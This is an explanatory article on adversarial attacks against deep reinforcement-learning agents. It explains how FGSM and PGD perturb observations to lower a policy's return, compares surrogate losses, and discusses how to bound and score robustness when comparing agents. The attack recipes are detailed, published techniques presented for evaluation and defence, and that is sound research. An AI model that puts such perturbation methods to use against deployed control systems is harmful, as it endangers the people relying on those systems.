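# Gradient-based attacks on discrete-action policies and how to compare the robustness of trained agents

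## What it means for one trained agent to be more robust than another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns the observation into the action. Researchers have trained such networks to play Atari games and Go, to control robots and to drive. As with networks that classify images, a change to the input that a person would not notice can change the output, and someone who can inspect the network can calculate such a change. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that such changes sharply lower the scores of trained game-playing agents.

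Two agents can earn the same score when nobody tampers with their observations, yet the same attack can sharply lower one agent's score and leave the other's unchanged. To call one agent more robust, we need to specify what the attacker may do and what counts as the worst outcome.

### Agents, scores and return

The state is the full condition of the environment, such as the position and speed of the ball in the video game Pong. The agent's policy is the trained rule that maps each observation to an action. A discrete-action policy chooses from a fixed, finite list of actions, such as joystick moves. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, such as one game. Theoretical work usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Because games and agents can both involve chance, researchers compare agents by their expected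 return, written J(π) for a policy π, and estimate it by averaging returns over many episodes.

A deep Q-network (DQN) computes a Q-value for each action, which estimates the discounted reward the agent will receive if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value. Other algorithms train a network to output a probability for each action. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) also estimates the reward to expect from each state and uses this estimate to train the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization) discourages large changes to the policy in a single training update.

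An agent of this second type can either draw its action at random according to the probabilities or take the most probable one. In the latter case, it decides just as a DQN does. The network outputs a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the next highest. Tampering with an observation changes such an agent's action only if it gives a different action the highest score.

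### What the attacker may do

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. The attacker considered here wants to lower the agent's return and is "white-box", meaning it has full knowledge of the network, including its weights. An agent that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

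The attacker can change the agent's observations but not the environment itself, so altering pixels on a Pong screen does not move the ball. The budget, ε, limits the size of the change, usually in the ℓ∞ norm, which means that no pixel or feature may change by more than ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 is one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

Observations are one of five targets of attack that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) list in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, along with the environment, rewards, actions and policies. Some of the literature on "robust reinforcement learning" concerns changes to the environment, such as a robot with a heavier leg or a floor with less friction. An agent could handle those changes well and still do badly when its observations are attacked.

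Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the observation attack its standard formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. One step of it runs as follows:

1. The environment is in state s.
2. The attacker replaces s with some s′ from a permitted set B(s), typically all the points within ε of s.
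3. The agent receives s′ and chooses its action from that.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves to its next state, starting from the true s.

The worst-case return is the lowest expected return that any attacker following these rules can cause. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) writes it as J(π^wc), where π^wc is the policy π acting on observations altered by the strongest such attacker. At a given budget, one agent is more robust than another if its worst-case return is higher.

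For an agent that always takes its top-scoring action, the worst-case value V of a state obeys a simple equation:

V(s) = the minimum, over s′ in B(s), of [expected reward + γ × expected V(next state)], when the agent takes the action π(s′) in s.

There may be infinitely many permitted s′, but they matter only through the actions they trigger. So at each state the attacker in effect chooses among the few actions that some permitted observation would trigger, and picks the one with the worst long-term outcome for the agent. That action need not have the worst immediate reward, because the attacker may do more damage by steering the agent into a dangerous state that leads to larger losses later.

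Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the true worst-case values. A laptop can do this when the environment has only a handful of states. Worst-case return is easy to define but very hard to measure for agents like the Atari players that Huang and colleagues attacked, which take in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Nobody can list all the possible states or search every permitted change to each one.

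### Why the clean return leaves the question open

An agent's clean return is the return it earns when nobody tampers with its observations. A high clean return does not imply a high worst-case return, and a small invented example shows why.

Suppose two agents, A and B, observe two features, s1 and s2, which are always equal in clean play. Each agent scores two actions and takes the first when the score gap (first score minus second) is positive. Agent A's gap is s1, and agent B's is 10·s1 − 9·s2. These gaps are equal whenever s1 = s2, so in clean play the agents choose the same actions with the same margins and earn the same return, and clean testing cannot distinguish them.

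Now take the state s1 = s2 = 0.5, where both gaps are 0.5. If an attacker can move each feature by at most ε, the most the attacker can change a weighted sum is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Huang and colleagues give the recipe for a linear function, which is to move every feature by the full ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight. The smallest change that closes the gap is therefore the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights:

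- Agent A: 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. The attacker has to push s1 all the way down to zero.
- Agent B: 0.5 / (10 + 9) = 0.5 / 19 ≈ 0.026. The attacker lowers s1 slightly and raises s2 slightly, and the two effects add up.

Any change larger than these flips the action. B gives way to a change about one-nineteenth the size of the one A can absorb.

In clean play, s1 always equals s2, so any two weights that add up to 1 produce the same behaviour. Training on clean play therefore gives no reason to prefer weights of 1 and 0 over 10 and −9. An attacker can make s1 and s2 differ, so that these weights no longer behave identically. Real observations contain many near-duplicates, such as neighbouring pixels or successive frames, so a trained agent can have large opposing weights that cancel in ordinary play.

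The comparison still depends on the threat model. Below a budget of 0.026, neither agent changes its action at this state, and above 0.5 both do. An attacker who could only shift both features together by the same amount would need a budget of 0.5 against either agent, so the two would be equally robust to that attack.

Random noise would be a poor substitute for the attacker. With a budget of 0.03, an attacker flips B's action at this state every time, while uniform random noise of up to 0.03 on each feature flips it in fewer than 1% of tries. With thousands of features, noise can be a much worse substitute. Carlini and colleagues similarly point out that random testing can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the fault.

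The agent with the higher clean return can also be the less robust one. Zhang and colleagues built a world with three states and two actions in which the correct action earns a reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the best policy without an attacker has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Their attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. By always showing a state that calls for the other action, it makes this policy choose wrongly at every step and reduces its return to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and chooses each action with equal probability has a return of 50 with or without the attacker. This example has no neural network, so better network training would not fix the weakness. A follow-up paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), separates this intrinsic weakness of a policy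 from the weakness of the network that computes it. Agent B above has the second kind of weakness, and worst-case return includes the effects of both.

### Who needs the comparison

The question of which agent is more robust comes up when clean scores don't separate the options. An engineer may have several checkpoints (copies of the network saved at different points in training) with nearly equal returns, or a researcher may want to know whether one training algorithm tends to produce more robust agents than another. Agents are likely to differ in robustness because an agent's own actions determine which situations it trains on. Huang and colleagues note that even the random starting weights affect what an agent encounters, and that policies for the same task may rely on quite different features.

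Developers of defences also need to compare the robustness of agents. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested agents trained with DQN, PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC) in a lunar-landing game and a highway-driving simulator, across 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. Some of the defences reduced return more than the attacks they were meant to stop. Mohan and colleagues also complain that most studies use their own attack settings, budgets and metrics, which makes robustness claims hard to compare across papers.

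*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points to driving, robotics, network security and energy management as areas where robustness matters. In some of these a deliberate attacker is plausible, and in others the worry is a faulty sensor or a gap between the simulator and the real world.

### Bounds from above and below

Since nobody can usually compute the worst-case return exactly, the practical approach is to trap it between two numbers.

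The expected return under any permitted attack (the attacked return) is an upper bound on the worst-case return, because the best attacker does at least as much damage. Clean return is also an upper bound, since it is the return when the attacker does nothing. A weak attack gives a true but nearly useless bound and makes the agent look robust. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) found this with image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*: several recently proposed defences had looked sound, but a different type of attack cut their accuracy to near zero.

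The history for agents is similar. On two simulated walking robots, earlier strong attacks left a small positive return, but the attacker that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021 made the robots run the wrong way and collect a large negative return. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Korkmaz showed in 2023 that even leading agents trained for robustness remained susceptible to a further type of perturbation. Each new attack lowered the upper bound on robustness by exposing fragility the agents already had.

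The lower number has to come from a proof, or certificate. The simplest kind shows that no permitted change alters any action the agent takes, so the worst-case return equals the clean return. Proving something useful is much harder when a few actions can change. Andam and colleagues, correcting a constant in the 2020 paper, bound the return lost by 2R/(1 − γ)² times the share of states at which the best attacker changes the action. Here R is the largest absolute value of the reward, and the share is taken over the states of clean play, with early ones weighted more. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000 and the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useful only if the share is below one in 200.

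Results on Pong from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues show how the two bounds work together. The paper compares an ordinary DQN with two versions of SA-DQN, a DQN trained with a penalty when a permitted change could bring another action's score close to the top-scoring action's. During training, one version searches for such a change with projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step gradient attack. The other uses a convex relaxation, a calculation that overestimates what any change could do. The figures are for 50 episodes at ε = 1/255, and game scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

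| Agent | Clean return | Return under 10-step PGD | Actions proved safe from change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN (PGD) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| SA-DQN (convex) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |

The attack reduced the ordinary DQN's return to −21, the lowest score the game allows, so its worst case is known. The convex SA-DQN's worst case is also known to be 21 for those episodes, because no attacker within the budget could have changed any of its moves. The convex SA-DQN is therefore more robust than the ordinary DQN on those episodes. The PGD version also returned 21 under attack, but has no proof that this is its worst case. It may be as robust as the convex version, or a stronger attack might lower its return to as little as −21.

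In general, we can say that agent A is more robust than agent B only if the lower bound on A's worst-case return lies above the upper bound on B's. An attack on B can provide the upper bound, but the lower bound on A requires a proof. If an attack reduces A's return to 18 and B's to 5, we know that B's worst case is no better than 5, but we don't yet know that A's is any better than B's.

Both bounds must also concern the same agent and the same attacker, and published ones often do not. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) proves lower bounds for a smoothed policy, which adds random noise to each observation before acting. Its attack budget covers the whole episode. Measured in the ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance) and spread evenly over 200 steps, a whole-episode budget of ε allows only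 about 0.07ε per step. Such a bound cannot be compared with the return of the original, unsmoothed agent under an attacker who may use the full ε at every step.

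## How a gradient attack is computed against an agent that picks one action

The better an attacker searches, the closer the attacked return comes to the worst-case return. Most attackers with access to the network search with gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which some quantity changes with each pixel or feature of the observation, so it shows which way to change each one. When an agent always takes its top-scoring action, the difficulty is finding a quantity with a useful gradient.

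### Replacing the choice with probabilities

Suppose a DQN's Q-values for three actions are (10, 9, 5), so it takes the first action. Brightening one pixel slightly might change them to (9.99, 9.01, 5), which wouldn't change the action. The choice is an argmax, the position of the largest number in a list. It stays the same until another Q-value becomes the largest, then switches abruptly to that action. Its gradient is therefore zero for almost every observation.

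Huang and colleagues repaired this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(Q_i / T) / Σ_j exp(Q_j / T)

T is the temperature, which Huang and colleagues set to 1. The Q-values (10, 9, 5) become probabilities of about (0.73, 0.27, 0.005), which change smoothly with every pixel. The attacker differentiates the cross-entropy loss J = −log p(a\*), where a\* is the action the agent takes on the clean observation. Raising J makes a\* less probable. Only the attacker uses the softmax, and the agent still takes the action with the largest Q-value. A3C and PPO agents already output probabilities, so the attacker can use J directly.

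J is a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that the attacker optimises in place of the return, because the return depends on how the environment responds to each action and the attacker usually can't differentiate the environment. Using J assumes that the agent plays well, since J treats the action the agent picks on the unperturbed observation as the correct one.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

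Let g be the gradient of J at the clean observation x, and let η be the change the attacker makes. For small changes, J is nearly linear:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + Σ_i g_i η_i

The last term is a weighted sum, so under an ℓ∞ budget the recipe for linear functions applies again, with the gradient's entries as the weights. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues took from work on image classifiers. Other norms give other solutions to the same linear problem. With d features, they used:

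- ℓ∞ norm, no feature changes by more than ε: η = ε · sign(g).
- ℓ2 norm, total length at most ε√d: η = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂, a step straight along the gradient.
- ℓ1 norm, absolute changes adding up to at most εd: push the features with the largest |g_i| to the end of their range, one after another, until the budget runs out.

For an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the ℓ∞ attacker shifts every pixel by a thousandth of the brightness range. The ℓ1 attacker can make changes that total about 28 times the brightness range, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong frame, the ℓ1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one. Every change that satisfies the ℓ∞ constraint also satisfies the ℓ2 and ℓ1 constraints at the same ε, so the ℓ1 attacker has the most freedom, and a reported ε is hard to interpret without its norm.

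When the loss is linear in the observation, FGSM finds the perturbation within the budget that increases the loss most. Huang and colleagues explain its success on real networks by noting that they often learn piecewise linear functions with surprisingly large pieces. If the gradient changes within the budget, though, a single step can miss a harmful observation that is closer or in a slightly different direction.

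### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. For an ℓ∞ budget it works like this:

1. Start at the clean observation, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by the step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Any feature that is now more than ε from its clean value returns to the limit, and any pixel outside the valid brightness range returns to the end of that range.
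5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then show the agent the result.

The step size and the number of steps have to suit the budget. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) used seven steps of 2 brightness levels, with a budget of 4 levels out of 255 in either direction. Seven such steps cover up to 14 levels, enough to cross the permitted range of 8. Seven steps of half a level would cover only 3.5, too few to reach the edge of the range from the middle.

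More steps don't guarantee a stronger attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that on image classifiers, the loss levels off after a few iterations when the step size is fixed. The paper's alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at set points. It halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

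The random start matters because gradient ascent can get stuck at a point where every small move lowers the loss, even though a better point exists elsewhere in the budget. Running PGD from several random starts and keeping the best result reduces that risk but takes more computation. According to Schott and colleagues, FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while PGD needs tens to hundreds. An attack on an agent repeats this computation at every step of every episode. Fifty episodes of 1,000 steps under 10-step PGD take 500,000 gradient computations, and using five random starts raises that to 2.5 million.

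### What the attacker optimises

FGSM and PGD work with any differentiable loss, and researchers have proposed several. In the table, x is the clean observation, x′ the altered one, p the probabilities and z the raw scores (Q-values, or the inputs to a policy network's softmax).

| Surrogate loss | Quantity the attacker maximises |
|---|---|
| Best-action loss | −log p(a\*) at x′, where a\* is the agent's clean choice |
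| Worst-action loss | log p(a_w) at x′, where a_w is the action with the lowest Q-value at x |
| Policy attack | −Σ_a p(a at x′) · log p(a at x) |
| Divergence loss | a distance between the probabilities at x and at x′ |
| Margin loss | highest rival score at x′ minus the score of a\* at x′ |
| Ratio loss | the margin loss divided by (highest score minus third-highest score) at x′ |

With two actions, the best-action, worst-action and margin losses all push the observation in the same direction, because lowering one action's probability raises the other's. The directions can differ when there are three or more actions.

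Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the worst-action loss. They objected that an attacker who lowers the best action's probability may only move the agent to its second choice, which could be nearly as good. An image classifier has no worst label, but an agent does have a worst action. Their attack also checks its own work:

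1. Compute the gradient of the worst-action loss at the true observation and scale it to length 1.
2. Draw a number of random step lengths and move the observation along that direction by each.
3. At each resulting point, find the action the agent would take.
4. Look up that action's Q-value in the true state, and keep the point whose action has the lowest.

Step 4 uses the true state because the environment will carry out the action in that state. Pattanaik and colleagues tested the attack on agents that balance a pole on a cart or drive an underpowered car up a hill. Both the attack and a version that replaced the gradient with random noise but kept the Q-value check lowered the return more than Huang and colleagues' FGSM did. A multi-step gradient attack without the check was less effective than the noise. Observations in these tasks have only two or four numbers, so random sampling covers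 the possibilities far better than it would on an Atari screen. Still, the result suggests that checking an action's Q-value can matter as much as having a gradient.

Wang started from the quantity that Pattanaik and colleagues were after. A one-step attacker should minimise the expected Q-value, Σ_a p(a at x′) · Q(x, a), but may not have access to Q. Suppose the policy is optimal among policies with a given amount of randomness. Then its probabilities are a softmax of the Q-values at some temperature μ, so Q(x, a) equals μ · log p(a at x) plus a constant. Substituting this turns the minimisation into the "policy attack" in the table, which needs only the policy. As the policy becomes deterministic, the policy attack becomes the worst-action loss. Wang does not claim that the best-action loss is equivalent to either, and the derivation fails for a policy that is far from optimal. (Anyone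 reimplementing the attack should follow the formula, because the printed pseudocode has the opposite sign and would push the agent towards its preferred action.)

Wang compared the losses on PPO agents in three Atari games, using the same PGD settings throughout and inferring the worst action from the policy. Some agents had trained normally, and others partly on perturbed observations. Each figure is an average return over 2,500 episodes.

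| Game and training | No attack | Best-action loss | Worst-action loss | Policy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, ordinary | 99.4 | 11.2 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Boxing, perturbed | 96.9 | 84.2 | 94.1 | 82.7 |
| Space Invaders, ordinary | 2,836 | 133 | 68 | 63 |
| Space Invaders, perturbed | 2,395 | 1,995 | 2,215 | 2,000 |
| Carnival, ordinary | 4,387 | 766 | 524 | 542 |
| Carnival, perturbed | 3,781 | 3,567 | 3,694 | 3,575 |

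In all three games, the worst-action loss did more damage than the best-action loss to ordinary agents, but less to agents trained on perturbed observations. This is probably because the attacker often couldn't make the agent choose the worst action within the budget, and aiming only at that action can miss a closer one that would also hurt. The choice of loss therefore affects how robust an agent looks. For example, the score of the Boxing agent trained on perturbed observations fell by about 3 points under the worst-action loss and 13 under the best-action loss.

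The case for divergence losses comes from a theorem by Zhang and colleagues (2020), which shows that an attacker can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the clean and perturbed policies. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Their attack maximises a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025), Duan, Zhang and colleagues preferred the Bhattacharyya distance, which for discrete actions is −log Σ_a √(p(a at x) · p(a at x′)). On three simulated driving tasks, their attack cut undefended agents' rewards by about 19% more than the best rival attack. They say the method also suits discrete actions, but their tests used continuous steering and speed. Part of their argument was that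 an agent can make up for a spoiled action by taking a neighbouring one, but joystick moves have no such neighbours.

Divergence losses have two drawbacks against an agent that takes its most probable action. The divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean observation, so the gradient there is also zero and the attack must start from a random point. The divergence can also grow without changing the action. If the clean probabilities are (0.73, 0.27), swapping them to (0.27, 0.73) changes the action and gives a KL divergence of 0.46. Moving them to (0.99, 0.01) gives a larger divergence of 0.67, so an attacker who maximises the divergence would prefer this second change even though it leaves the action the same.

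The margin loss has no such ambiguity, because it is positive exactly when the action has changed. Carlini and Wagner introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) to find the smallest change that would make an image classifier output a chosen label. They minimised the size of the change plus a multiple of max(highest other score − target's score, −κ), where κ sets how far the target's score must exceed the next highest. Of the seven objectives they compared, a margin computed on the raw scores worked best. On handwritten digits with a random target label, it succeeded on all 1,000 test cases. The same margin computed on softmax probabilities succeeded on 44% to 74%, depending on how the attack kept pixel values in range.

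Croce and Hein also found that changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the attack algorithm did. On image classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, average accuracy was 54.8% under PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 50.4% under PGD with the margin loss, and 54.0% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

An attacker using the margin loss can still waste effort on a runner-up that no permitted change could make the top-scoring action, even when a permitted change could do so for a lower-scoring action. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted attack takes less computation than attacking every target in turn but is often less accurate. Attacking every target takes a lot of computation with 1,000 image labels, but only five targeted runs per step against an agent with six actions.

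### How the scale of the scores changes the attack

Multiplying all of a DQN's Q-values by the same positive number doesn't change which action the agent picks in any state, so the worst-case return stays the same. But it changes the softmax probabilities, and therefore any attack that uses them.

Croce and Hein give the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For three actions, with action 1 in the lead, it is:

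∇J = −(1 − p₁)∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ + p₃∇z₃

At Q = (10, 9, 5), the weights on the three terms are about −0.27, 0.27 and 0.005, so the attack works almost entirely by narrowing the gap between the two highest Q-values.

Multiplying the Q-values by 200 gives (2000, 1800, 1000). The runner-up's probability becomes e^(−200), or about 10^(−87). The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10^(−45), so the computer stores the probability as zero and p₁ as exactly 1, which makes all three weights zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the observation unchanged, and so does PGD unless a random start lands where the gap is much smaller. The attacked return would equal the clean return, even though the agent is as fragile as before.

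The problem starts well before the gap reaches 200. Once the leader's score is more than about 17 above the runner-up's, 1 − p₁ rounds to zero but p₂ does not. The attack then raises the runner-up's score even if the leader's score rises too. At a gap of about 104, p₂ also rounds to zero.

Dividing the Q-values by 100 has a different effect. The probabilities become (0.34, 0.34, 0.32), and the weights are −0.66, 0.34 and 0.32, so the attack pushes almost as hard for the third action as for the runner-up. Take an invented agent with two features. The leader's score depends on neither. The runner-up's score rises by 2 per unit of the first feature and by 1 per unit of the second, while the third action's score falls by 3 and rises by 1. The budget is 0.4. Here is what FGSM does, with the resulting scores all on the original scale:

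| Scores used by the attack | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Leader | Runner-up | Third | Action changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | +0.4 | +0.4 | 10 | 10.2 | 4.2 | yes |
| Q × 200 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 | no |
| Q ÷ 100 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 10 | 8.6 | 6.6 | no |

With the margin loss, the gradient is ∇z₂ − ∇z₁ at every scale, apart from a positive factor that FGSM removes by taking the sign. FGSM then raises both features and changes the action in all three cases.

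Attacks that use the size of the gradient as well as its sign can still go wrong with a margin loss if the scores are extreme. Croce and Hein designed the ratio loss to prevent this. For Q = (10, 9, 5) it equals −(10 − 9)/(10 − 5) = −0.2, and multiplying the scores by 200 leaves it unchanged at −200/1000 = −0.2. The loss needs a third-highest score, so it can't be used on an agent with only two actions. Their version for attacks that aim for a chosen action also needs a fourth-highest score.

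Researchers have mistaken the effect of large scores for robustness before. Defensive distillation, a defence for image classifiers, trained a network with the softmax at a high temperature T and then used it at temperature 1. It seemed to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded every time. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains that training at temperature T makes the softmax's inputs about T times larger, and fixes the attack by dividing them by T. Croce and Hein found the same problem in another published classifier, where PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make it work.

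The question is still open for image classifiers. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that training at high temperatures gives "enormous robustness" against gradient-based untargeted attacks. The gain may be real, but training at a high temperature can also lead a network to learn larger scores, which would weaken a cross-entropy attack at temperature 1 in the same way. Testing the claim therefore requires an attack that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

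### Comparing a DQN with a PPO agent

Q-values are in units of reward. If an engineer multiplied every reward in a game by 200 and training otherwise went the same way, the new DQN would play identically, but its Q-values would be 200 times larger. A cross-entropy attack at temperature 1 could then make the new DQN look invulnerable even if it made the original look fragile.

The difference between two of a PPO agent's scores is the logarithm of the ratio of those actions' probabilities. A gap of 200 would mean that the agent tries its second choice once in 10^87 attempts, which is unlikely in an agent that learned by trying different actions. Temperature 1 is the temperature at which a PPO agent acts if it samples its actions, but for a DQN it is the attacker's arbitrary choice.

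If an experimenter runs the same cross-entropy attack on DQN and A3C agents, as Huang and colleagues did, the attack's strength may therefore differ between the two for reasons unrelated to robustness. The same problem can arise between checkpoints of a single PPO agent. If the later checkpoint is more confident, its cross-entropy gradients are smaller, and at extreme confidence they vanish. Using the margin loss on every agent's raw scores avoids this problem. For a DQN, an alternative is to repeat the cross-entropy attack at several temperatures and report the lowest average return.

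Pattanaik and colleagues' check needs a Q-value for each action. A DQN supplies these, but PPO normally learns only the value of each state, so using the check on both agents requires training a Q-function for the PPO agent first. Otherwise, the DQN faces a more thorough attack than the PPO agent.

### Changing an action and lowering the return

All the losses based on probabilities or margins measure a change in the agent's decision, but some changes don't reduce its reward. For example, when the ball in Pong is moving away, the paddle can make any of several moves and still have time to get back into place. An attack could change the action at every one of those steps without making the agent lose a point.

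If the Q-values are accurate for the agent's clean play and the agent is left alone afterwards, changing one action lowers its expected return by the difference between the two actions' Q-values. With Q = (10, 9, 5), switching the agent to its second choice lowers the return by 1, and switching it to its third lowers it by 5. Without discounting, the total loss over an episode is the sum of these differences over the states the agent visits under attack. Twenty changes that each reduce the return by 1 therefore do as much damage as four that each reduce it by 5.

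If an agent has few actions, an attacker can run a targeted PGD attack for every alternative action at each step, then use the successful attack whose target action has the lowest Q-value. This approximates the attacker in the worst-case equation, but PGD may fail to find an observation that triggers a given action even when one exists, and the Q-values assume that the attack stops after the current step. Zhang and colleagues add that the Q-function or value estimate from the agent's own training can be a poor guide for an attacker.

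Because Q-values assume that the attack stops after the current step, an attack that relies on them can miss the most damaging moves. For example, when an agent is walking beside a cliff, the Q-value of a step towards the edge is nearly as high as that of the best action if the agent can step back on its next turn. But an attacker that is still active on that turn can make the agent take a second step and fall. Finding such sequences takes an attacker that plans over the whole episode.

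## How robustness is scored and two agents are compared

Attacking each agent over many episodes produces a list of returns and a record of which actions changed. Researchers turn these into a single score in several ways, and the choice of score can change which of two agents looks more robust. A comparison can also mislead if one agent was already better before the attack, or if the gap comes from a few lucky episodes or one lucky training run.

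In the table, C is an agent's average clean return, A is its average attacked return at a given budget, and U is the average return of an agent that picks its actions at random.

| Measure | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked return | A | How much reward does the agent still collect? |
| Ratio | A / C | What share of its clean return does it keep? |
| Ratio above random | (A − U) / (C − U) | What share of its advantage over random play does it keep? |
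| Action-flip rate | steps where the attack changes the action, divided by all steps | How often does the attack change a decision? |
| Halving budget | smallest ε at which A falls to C / 2 | How large a change does the attacker need? |
| Normalised area | area under the curve of A against ε, divided by C times the largest ε | How well does the agent do across a range of budgets? |
| CVaR (conditional value at risk) | average return of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5% | How bad are the bad episodes? |

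All of these depend on the attack, unlike certified measures, which hold for every attacker within the budget.

### Points and ratios

Suppose an attack lowers one agent's return from 400 to 200 and another's from 100 to 90. The first agent collects more than twice as much reward as the second under attack, but it keeps only 50% of its clean return, while the second keeps 90%. The first is the better choice for use under this attack. The fraction of clean return kept is more useful for studying how much of an agent's skill depends on accurate observations, but it can make weak agents look better than they are, because an agent that ignores its observations keeps 100% of its return, however low that is.

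Published results contain the same conflict. Andam and colleagues trained agents to move Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Two of their methods, SA and RaC-SA, penalise changes in the policy under permitted perturbations, but RaC-SA adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. Under the most damaging attack, the SA agent's return fell from 3,555 to 1,129 and the RaC-SA agent's from 2,276 to 1,074. The SA agent's return under attack was slightly higher, but it was 32% of its return without an attack, compared with 47% for the RaC-SA agent.

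A ratio also makes sense only if a return of zero means the agent achieved nothing. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, zero means an even game. An agent that falls from −10 to −20 has a ratio of 2, as if the attack had doubled its performance. Even when all the scores are positive, the ranking can depend on where zero is. Suppose one Pong agent falls from 20 to 10 and another from 4 to 1. Their ratios are 0.50 and 0.25, so the first looks more robust. If we add 21 to every score, so that the scale runs from 0 to 42, the ratios become 31/41 = 0.76 and 22/25 = 0.88, and the second looks more robust.

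Subtracting the random agent's return means that adding a constant to every return no longer changes the result. A value of 1 means the attack did no damage, 0 means the attacked agent does no better than random play, and a negative value means it does worse. The measure becomes unstable when the agent is barely better than random even without an attack. If a random Pong agent averages −20 and the trained agent averages −18, an error of one point in the attacked return changes the ratio by 0.5. For a trained agent that averages 20, the same error changes it by 0.025. Mohan and colleagues, who report normalised areas, found values above 1 for a lunar-landing PPO agent that was close to random.

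*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a different normalisation, common for Atari games, that sets a random agent's score to 0 and an average human's to 1. This preserves the ranking of agents within a game because they are all scaled by the same two reference scores, whereas dividing by each agent's own clean return can change the ranking.

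### Changed actions

To measure the action-flip rate, the evaluator runs the network on the true and the altered observation at each step and compares the top-scoring action for each. If an agent samples its actions, two draws can differ by chance, so the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities is a better measure.

The flip rate helps explain an agent's return under attack. If the agent loses no reward, the attack may have failed to change its actions, or it may have changed actions that didn't matter. A flip rate near zero suggests the first, and a high one suggests the second. The flip rate can't replace the return, though, because some action changes reduce reward far more than others. A Pong agent that changes its move on 2% of steps, each time just as the ball arrives, can lose more points than one that changes its move on 60% of steps at harmless moments.

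The flip rate also depends on which states the evaluator measures it over. An attacked agent may reach states that it never sees in clean play, so the rate over attacked episodes can differ from the rate over clean ones. In either case, the measured rate is a lower bound on the fraction of those states where some perturbation within the budget would change the action, because the attack may fail to find one that exists.

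### Curves over several budgets

An agent can be more robust than another at a small budget and less robust at a large one. Here are two invented agents tested at budgets of 0, 1 and 3 units:

| Agent | Return at ε = 0 | At ε = 1 | At ε = 3 | Normalised area | Halving budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 90 | 20 | 68% | 2.1 |
| Second | 100 | 60 | 50 | 63% | 3.0 |

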